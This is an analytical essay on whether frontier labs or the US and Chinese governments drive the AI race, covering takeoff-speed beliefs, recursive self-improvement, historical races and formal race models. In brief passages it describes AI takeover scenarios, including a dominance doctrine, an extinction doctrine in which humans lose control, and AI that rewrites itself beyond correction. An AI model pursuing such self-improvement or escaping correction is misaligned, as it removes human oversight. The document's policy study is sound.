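# Who drives the US–China AI race: competing labs or rival states, when firms expect a faster takeoff than governments do

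## Background: the US–China AI race and the disagreement over takeoff speed

The US–China AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence and turn it into wealth and military power. Companies do nearly all the building, while the two governments fund them, buy from them and restrict them. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the claim that America is racing other countries for "global dominance" in the technology.

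The companies and governments in the US–China AI race differ on what they are racing toward. Several heads of leading American companies expect AI to start improving itself within a few years and then to advance very quickly. The two governments' published plans focus mostly on the slower spread of useful AI through industry and public administration.

### The companies and the governments

Frontier labs are companies that build the most capable general AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023, compete with them. The main Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, and their best models run some months behind the American ones. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations,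 Goldstein attributed the American lead mainly to better access to computing power and doubted that it would last. The Chinese lab Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market in AI chips, earns money whichever lab is ahead and wants to sell to Chinese labs too. It has called US limits on those sales "misguided".

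White House AI policy in 2025 ran largely through two men from the technology industry. David Sacks, an investor, was President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was a senior adviser. Both have since left. Krishnan was due to leave at the end of June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Congress, which writes the statutes, usually takes years to pass them.

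China's party-state (the Communist Party and the government it runs) steers the economy through published plans. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030.

### The terms of the argument

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The same system could keep a firm's accounts and design a drug trial. Definitions vary, and *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) collects several. OpenAI's charter describes an autonomous system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", whereas the researchers who popularised the term in the early 2000s required only the abilities of a competent person.

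Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. If a model matched a good engineer in January, in a fast takeoff it would surpass every engineer by December. In a slow one, the best engineers might still be ahead of it ten years later.

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, describes the end point as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Such a system would devise and test changes to the way models learn, then use those that worked to train a new model, which would do the same job better and sooner. The speed of progress would then depend on compute, the computing power used to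 train and run AI models, rather than on human researchers. A lab with twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many of these experiments. Anthropic also describes a limit, known as Amdahl's law: when one part of a process speeds up, the slow parts determine the total time. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck.

Because compute matters so much, the US government uses export controls to limit which advanced chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to Chinese buyers or let them use. Alibaba, for example, has not been free to order Nvidia's best chips since the Biden administration's rules of October 2022.

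A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that nobody can challenge the country or company that holds it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrated it with a country three years behind in AI, whose army might look like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how a fast takeoff could give one side a lead that rivals cannot close. Under what the paper calls the dominance doctrine, once AI does AI research, whoever is ahead improves faster than everyone behind, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI for weapons design, cyberattacks and arms production, and can easily disable an opponent's defences. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect much the same speed but think humans would lose control of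 the AI. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect slower progress, with AI taking over a great deal of human work, perhaps nearly all of it, without overturning the military balance.

### What the labs expect

The takeoff belief gap is the difference between the takeoff speed a lab expects and the speed its own government expects. On the lab side, Amodei wrote in his essay that if the trend linking more compute to more capable models continues "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to act, and he estimates that AI could go from a toy to the full country of geniuses in that time.

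Anthropic's report of the same month contains the figures behind this confidence. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and the length of task that models can finish alone had been doubling about every four months. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude made that code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company concluded that full self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and argued that this is a reason to have the means to slow development down.

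Anthropic's engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company wrote that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The models are still weak at choosing what to research. Anthropic took 129 moments when its own researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. Anthropic also says the trend could stall, though it thinks this is unlikely.

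OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, announced that the company now had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress towards "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Fortune (2026) described the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. People still do much of the steering, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

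Labs have reasons to talk like this whatever they believe, since forecasts of enormous power attract money and attention. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train", and Scientific American reported that sceptics see a business strategy in Anthropic's warnings. Some forecasts have also been wrong. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That September the blogger Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, estimated that the true figure was closer to 40%. But soon after Amodei made the prediction, Zvi had argued that Anthropic had nothing to gain from it unless Amodei believed it. That seems right, and OpenAI, which sets target dates for its research goals, is at least acting as though it believes its own timelines.

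### What Washington has said

The clearest comparison of lab and government views comes from late summer 2025, when people on both sides spoke within weeks of each other. On 31 August, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI was still on track to be "buildable end of 2026", with many copies running in 2027. Krishnan, then still at the White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

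How much those two statements conflict depends on the meaning of "imminent". Zvi, who quoted both men, thought Krishnan's view was reasonable if he meant the next six months or perhaps a year, but wrong over the few years that matter for policy. Clark's date was sixteen months away, so the two men did contradict each other, though less sharply than their wording suggests.

Sacks had already addressed takeoff on X on 9 August 2025, writing that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to the summary in Lichtenberg's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025), he argued that the pessimists had assumed a rapid takeoff in which one model improved itself and left the others far behind, but that the top models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking each other. Sacks called AGI "overhyped". In the longer passages quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025),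 he wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", but also that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Anthropic's researchers also see that people still choose the goals, but they expect this limitation to fade.

The previous month's Action Plan fits this outlook. It never uses the abbreviation AGI, and *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, welcomed the omission. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". This is a goal of diffusion, which means spreading AI through an economy or across the world, rather than building the most capable model first. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks was still warning that pessimism about AI could cause America to lose the race.

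The gap between the labs' and the officials' expectations is real but hard to express in years, because the labs give dates and the sceptical officials mostly just denied them. Much of the disagreement is also about when AGI will arrive, and Sacks's post is one of the few official statements on how fast things would move afterwards. The gap may be narrower now than it was in the summer of 2025. The officials' bluntest remarks are nearly a year older than Amodei's essay, and by June 2026 Amodei saw many policymakers becoming more open to action, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model proved alarmingly good at finding flaws in software.

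### Exceptions on both sides

Under President Biden the two camps were much closer. Transformer reported that after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, key officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. It listed its own main funder, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, among the likely influences on them. The Trump administration has also been divided. Vance has referred publicly to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon afterwards kills everyone. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that when one of the scenario's creators pushed the date back, Krishnan was angry at having been sold it. Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in early December 2026 and called for a pause on advanced AI.

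Lab leaders disagree with one another and sometimes contradict their own earlier statements. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was confident that his company knew how to build AGI. By that summer, Goldman reported, he was calling it "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, saw this as a manoeuvre to avoid regulation. Musk had thought AGI possible as early as 2025 or 2026. Nvidia, one of the companies with most at stake, does not share the labs' view, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has feuded publicly with Amodei about where AI is heading.

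A similar gap between companies and government seems to exist in China, though the companies pursuing AGI there have less money behind them. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they are pursuing AGI. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy.

### "Super Intelligence"

Official American documents from late 2026 can easily mislead readers about whether the government shares the labs' view of AI progress. On 29 September, Trump issued an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which tells executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. The labs use superintelligence to mean something that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, so readers could mistake the order for a sudden conversion to their view.

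Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" only changes the name. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the new term has the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. A service that suggests films would qualify. The legal definitions stay the same for now, according to *AI by any other name* (Dickey), but the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

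Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". On 4 December he explained his preference by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super." He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that some care was in order, but that is not a forecast. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says that Congress will reserve the new term for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. The White House's use of the term does not show how fast a takeoff the administration expects.

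Most of the people who are surest that AI will soon upend the balance of power work at private companies, while many of the officials who talk of a race against China have doubted that such a change is near. This disagreement raises the question of whether competition between companies or rivalry between governments drives the race.

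## What makes a race lab-driven or state-driven

The best-known argument that companies drive the race comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge. In the 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he wrote that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in many ways still is one. He added, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the race to AGI that does exist "is between predominantly US-headquartered companies, and is being run against each other". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, made the same point in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay for The Wire China. They wrote that American companies use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify their own race, while Beijing mainly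 wants to get AI into its economy. Both writers favour cooperation with China on AI risks, which this claim supports.

Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that American labs hurry because of each other. He also claims that the people who say China forces the pace are mostly American, and that many of them gain from saying so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, support the second claim. They quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", though they think some of those actors believe it. Either claim could be true without the other, since a lobbyist can exaggerate a Chinese threat that does make the company's engineers work faster.

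Other writers put more weight on governments. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, which would give both governments a reason of their own to hurry. A literature review by He and Heeks found that officials and policy pundits do most to promote the idea of an "AI cold war", because they see AI as vital to national security. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself described both kinds of rivalry in 2018, when he and Cave, in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, pointed to research groups competing for scarce talent and to states such as China announcing ambitions for global leadership.

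Some of this is real disagreement. But some of it comes from the word "drives", which can mean at least four different things.

### Four questions

1. Who sets the pace? This is whoever decides when a lab trains its next model, how much compute it uses and when the model goes on sale. It also matters which rival that person is watching.
2. Who pays? The money may come from investors, customers or taxpayers. A pension fund that owns Microsoft shares helps to pay for data centres without having any say over release dates.
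3. Who supplies the reasons? These are the people who argue that speed is necessary and delay dangerous, and whose figures everyone else repeats.
4. Who could stop it? This is whoever has the legal power or the practical means to slow things down, even if they have never used it.

Four different parties may prompt a project, pay for it, set its pace and have the power to stop it. A city might pay for a football stadium because the club insisted that the old one was falling down, while a building firm sets the pace and a judge could halt the work over a planning dispute. Arguing over which of them "drove" the project would be pointless.

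In a lab-driven race, labs race each other, so the pace would stay much the same if the foreign rival vanished. In a state-driven race, governments set the pace through what they order, fund or permit to beat another state. A government that leaves its labs unregulated because it fears China is therefore helping to set the pace, even if it gives them no money.

### Three tests

Both definitions depend on what would happen if the world were slightly different. Nobody can run that experiment, but describing it shows which evidence would help distinguish a lab-driven race from a state-driven one.

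One way to tell whether the race is lab-driven is to ask what American labs would do if every Chinese lab disappeared. If OpenAI kept to its training schedule because Anthropic and Google were keeping to theirs, the race would be lab-driven. If the American labs slowed down on their own, Chinese competition must have been hurrying them. But the disappearance would also remove a popular argument against regulation, so Congress might pass rules it had been putting off. The labs would then slow down because the government had stopped permitting a pace it had allowed because of China. So it matters whether the companies slow down before or after regulators act.

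Now suppose that every American lab except Anthropic vanishes, while the Chinese labs remain, with DeepSeek some months behind. If Anthropic responded by spending an extra six months on safety testing, its American competitors had probably been hurrying it. If it carried on at full speed, the reason would be less clear. It might fear DeepSeek, be under pressure from Washington, or just want the result soon, as a drug company with no competitors still wants its drug on the market.

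These two tests also leave a gap between the definitions. OpenAI might speed up because DeepSeek's cheap models were taking its customers. That race would not be lab-driven in the strict sense, because the foreign rival would matter, but it need not be state-driven either, because neither government need have done anything.

The last test is whether the race would change if the government's beliefs did. Suppose the president became convinced that takeoff would be fast. If the labs' spending and release dates looked the same a year later, the government either had no control over the pace or chose not to use it. If emergency funding or an order to halt changed them, the government had some control, but that would not prove it had been setting the pace before.

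Smaller versions of these events do happen, such as when a foreign lab releases a surprisingly good model, a domestic competitor falls behind, or an official changes their mind. The labs' responses are the closest thing to experimental evidence, although several such events usually happen at once.

### What is easy to mistake for a race

Commercial competition can be fierce without having a finish line. Toyota and Volkswagen have competed for decades, and neither expects the other's next car to end the contest. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that only a fast takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement would give a technology one critical point, where a competitor either has it or has nothing. If that is right, the gap between firms' and governments' takeoff expectations affects whether "race" is the right word. A lab that expects a fast takeoff sees a finish line,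 while an official who expects slow change sees competition in an important industry. The post also raises a problem for people who expect a fast takeoff. Its author knows of nobody who does so without also expecting disaster, since nobody could correct an AI that rewrote itself many times in one night.

Some sceptics question whether racing is worthwhile. Writers for the legal site Lawfare deny that military AI has a fixed endpoint, and they note that competitors copy and reverse-engineer one another's models, so getting ahead often speeds up the pursuers. Katja Grace, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She writes that chess champions may play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In the same way, labs may rush to build AI even though rushing is not in their own interest. To judge who drives the pace, though,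 it is enough to look at how the labs behave, so calling a race lab-driven does not mean that the labs are right to race.

People also confuse state subsidies with a state-driven race. Governments support industries for jobs, exports or prestige, and China did not support solar panels to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The summary of the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, 2026) describes American AI as driven by private investment and Chinese AI as driven by state planning. That describes who pays and who plans, but a plan to put AI into factories and hospitals could be entirely the work of the state and still have nothing to do with reaching AGI first.

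An arms race, in which two states build up weapons in response to each other, is narrower than a state-driven race. Even the Cold War fits this description imperfectly. According to War on the Rocks, several Cold War studies grew out of worries that this "action-reaction model" was distorting American strategy. According to Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, the strategist Colin Gray explained arms competitions by many considerations particular to each country. Rivalry between an army and a navy over budgets would be one. A military build-up can therefore continue after the enemy is gone, for reasons that have nothing to do with private companies, so the definition of a lab-driven race needs its second half, "because labs race each other".

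People can believe in a race that is not happening. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate dangers, the first of which can lead to the second. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the American race narrative takes hold. In June 2026 Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reported a similar view from British contributors to a Cambridge essay collection, who thought the accuracy of the arms-race framing mattered less than its potential to be self-fulfilling. Whoever supplies the reasons for racing may therefore also affect the pace.

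### Three earlier races

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, is the usual model of a state-driven race. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The US Army took over the original project in 1942 and set the schedule, and taxpayers paid the cost of about $2 billion. The chemical company DuPont did much of the work, building and running the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State for a profit of one dollar, but it did not set the pace. The president could have ended the project with an order. The initial reasons for the project, however, came from outside the government. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build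 such a bomb.

The Manhattan Project went through something like the first test. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies through Europe found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and the pace held even though the original rival was gone. The first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. No companies were racing each other to a bomb, so it would be a mistake to read the test as showing that the project was lab-driven. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the government kept giving the orders. By then it was hardly a race, because nobody else was close.

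The United States hurried to build missiles during the "missile gap" scare of 1957 to 1961 for reasons that were mostly wrong. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than they did. Officials estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have as many as 500 by 1962. The Air Force, which stood to receive the American missiles, produced the highest figures. An executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile, passed alarming numbers to Senator Stuart Symington, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. President Eisenhower had seen spy-plane photographs and doubted the gap existed. Satellite pictures settled the question, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still deployed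 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Governments set the pace of the missile build-up and paid for it, and Congress or the president could have stopped it. But much of the case for it came from people who would gain from more missiles. The build-up would have lost its purpose if the Soviet Union had vanished, and much of its urgency if Americans had known how few missiles the Soviets had. The political scientist Charles Glaser uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that is "poorly matched to its security environment". *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) borrows the term to argue that such mistaken fears led the United States to rush into weapons it did not necessarily need.

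Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying over China to past scares of this kind, in which groups with inside information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is fair, but there are two differences. The Air Force, unlike OpenAI and Nvidia, was part of the state. Also, satellites could photograph missile launchers, but a future takeoff can't be photographed, so a false alarm about AGI could last much longer.

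The race to sequence the human genome was between a publicly backed project and a private company, with no foreign enemy involved. The Human Genome Project, funded by the American government and partners such as the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, began in 1990 with a budget of $3 billion and a target of 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the cost. That September the public project moved its target up to 2003 and added an interim draft, then moved up the draft's date within months. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000.

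Here a company, Celera, set the pace for a government project with a far larger budget. Taxpayers and a charity funded the public project, and investors funded Celera. The public scientists had their own reason to hurry, because they feared that Celera would charge for access to the genome and patent parts of it. Each side could stop its own work but not the other's, although governments had some influence over Celera. Its shares fell sharply in March 2000, after President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called for raw genome data to be freely available. This was a race between a firm and a state, so neither label fits. If Celera had vanished, the public project would probably have gone back to roughly its old timetable. A government's schedule can depend on what a company does, even when officials say that they are the ones racing.

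### When states and firms depend on each other

A serious objection is that governments and AI companies may depend on each other too closely for it to make sense to ask which of them is driving the race. The labs rely on chips that governments control and electricity that governments help to connect, and they sell to the military. Governments cannot build a frontier model without the labs. JPMorganChase says that companies are producing the most important advances in AI but that "their success will increasingly track their country's" fortunes. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how American policy came to combine helping American companies pursue AGI with slowing China down. Those aims later shifted, but the interests of companies and government still overlapped. Phenomenal World (2025) described technology executives looking abroad for growth just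 as the Trump administration made diffusion its priority.

Some government officials used to work for AI companies. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology officials, was a managing director at Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, according to Transformer. If someone like that argues in a White House meeting for moving faster, it is hard to say whether the reason comes from a company or a state.

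The objection is right that many real cases will be mixed. It also weakens the first test, because a world without Chinese labs would differ in so many ways that nobody could be sure what American labs would do. But the four questions can still be answered when labs and governments depend on each other. DuPont and the Army needed each other, and it is still clear which of them set the schedule at Hanford. In the United States today, a company's managers choose its release dates and Congress could forbid a release, however much the company spends on lobbying.

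The objection is strongest when the third and fourth questions overlap. Suppose officials could stop the race but decline to regulate the labs because the labs have persuaded them that China would otherwise win. Under the definition above, such a race is partly state-driven because the government permits it in order to beat another state, even though the companies made the argument and choose the speed. The closest precedent is the missile gap, a claim that took satellite photographs to disprove. Equivalent evidence for AI would have to show what the labs and the Chinese government are actually doing.

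## How different takeoff beliefs change the choice to race

People who expect a fast takeoff usually also expect a huge prize for whoever gets there first, which is a reason to hurry, and a serious chance of disaster on the way, which is a reason to slow down. So it isn't obvious that a lab that believes in a fast takeoff should race harder than a government that doesn't. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of technology races that help answer this question, although nearly all of them assume that every player has the same beliefs.

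### The standard model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a Future of Humanity Institute report, sets out a model that many later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

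A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ, the spread in the teams' abilities, is small, the team that takes the fewest precautions will probably win.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. With n teams in the same position, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, so it gains εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals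 the loss, at s = μ/(en).

A team that knows only its own capability x sets its safety level at s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters, and the leader sets s = Δ/e. Both formulas hold while μ is too small for any team to choose full safety. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster for μ = 1.

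| What teams know | Risk of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en) | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

(When μ is larger than e, as in the bottom row at e = 0.5, the formula gains an extra term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).)

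More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous, and knowing less about capabilities makes it safer. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

Beliefs about takeoff speed affect this model through e. Someone who thinks the winner's lead will grow until nobody can challenge it will see second place as almost worthless and set e close to 1. Someone who expects AI to spread the way electricity did will set e much lower. When two teams know nothing of each other's abilities, raising e from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to one half.

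### How much a small lead is worth

In the standard model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. State i beats state j with probability exp(mkᵢ)/(exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)), where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 88% of the time if m is 10. Risk mostly rises with m, because states have reason to cut corners on safety only when doing so makes them much more likely to win.

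The closest thing to takeoff speed in the older models is m, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect people's beliefs about m to depend on how fast they think research will go. Their main historical case is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the British and American governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and American spending on it rose sharply while caution declined. That fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which alone would give a government reason to hurry.

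Decisiveness (m) also changes whether openness helps. When m is low, a state that can see it is far behind tends to give up, and the race calms down. When m is high, two states that can see they are level cut safety to get ahead. In one set of simulations, openness goes from helping to hurting at about m = 6. If that carries over to AI, a rule making labs disclose their progress could look sensible to an official who expects a slow takeoff and dangerous to a lab that expects a fast one.

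Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state will use a technology before it knows how to make it safe. A state that is behind decides based on how hostile its rivals are and how far behind it is. If they are only moderately hostile, or it is far behind, it holds off unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and it is fairly close, it uses the technology despite the risk, and catching up then reduces the danger to everyone. They also find that safety research can partly or wholly cancel its own benefit, because a state that was holding back may use the technology once it looks safer.

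### Models from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent argument is about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give the payoffs as advocates of racing see them: 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a lone racer and 0 for the side that holds back. They reject this picture, but note that an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement) would support two of its assumptions, that AGI is near and that it brings a decisive strategic advantage.

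Root's RAND Corporation paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and ends with each sabotaging the other. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. If AGI is powerful enough to be worth racing for, they say, it is also powerful enough that states could go to war over it or lose control of it. Each side should then prefer that nobody races, and would race only out of fear that the other will, which they call a trust dilemma.

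Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make both games special cases of one model. Two states each choose whether to pause or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They race if the winner's advantage is large enough, and they pause if losing control of the AI would be harmful enough. In between, both would pause if each could trust the other to do the same. The winner's advantage depends partly on how quickly a win turns into military power, and so on takeoff speed. Someone who comes to believe in a fast takeoff will usually raise their estimates of both the advantage and the harm from losing control, so the model gives no general answer on whether that belief makes them more or less likely to race.

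Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, claims that the size of the loss from a disaster doesn't affect the choice to deploy. Whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost I and, if the AI turns out safe (probability π), gets a share 1 − S of a prize V. The follower gets the share S. If the AI is unsafe, both lose D, so D cancels when a player compares leading with following. Each player deploys once V passes I/((1 − 2S)π). Takeoff beliefs affect this threshold through S. The threshold is I/π for a player who expects the follower to get nothing, but five times as high for a sceptic of fast takeoff who expects the follower to keep 40%.

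The cancellation works only because waiting does nothing to reduce the risk, since the rival deploys instead with the same odds of disaster. Tan also considers players who each think their own AI would be safer than the other's. This adds D(π_self − π_rival) to the value of going first, where D is the loss from a disaster and π is the chance of building safe AGI. If D is 100, a lab that gives itself a 90% chance and its rival 75% adds 15 to the value of going first, and the worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan calls this the Saviour's Trap and points to Amodei, Musk and Altman as people who have reasoned this way. Of these models, this one comes closest to showing players who disagree about takeoff speed, though their disagreement is about competence. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*,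 by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, does include beliefs about when AGI will arrive, but Tan describes its two players as symmetric.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two papers about firms, and in both they suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms each push ahead until they stop for good. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops, so the outcome depends on trust. If each thinks the other is probably the type that never stops, both race until disaster happens.

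*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of a firm's top speed. Two self-interested firms can hold each other to the pace of safety research if the yearly risk from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With α at 30%, β at 20% and safety research moving at half speed, the threshold is 5% a year. A lab that puts the yearly risk at 10% would then conclude that restraint can hold, though the firms might race instead, while an official who puts it at 1% would conclude that racing is the only outcome. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built.

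*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms increases both speed and risk. Past a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### Where a firm and its government come apart

Several assumptions in these models fail when a firm and a government disagree about takeoff. The models of international races treat a country as one player that sets its own speed and bears the consequences, but American companies choose their own speed.

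The models also tend to use a single number for how bad it is to lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that the United States would presumably have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain. Washington is in a similar position when Google races OpenAI, since neither is an enemy, but for OpenAI a loss to Google could be close to the worst outcome short of disaster. The government may therefore see little point in taking risks over a race that the firm believes threatens its survival.

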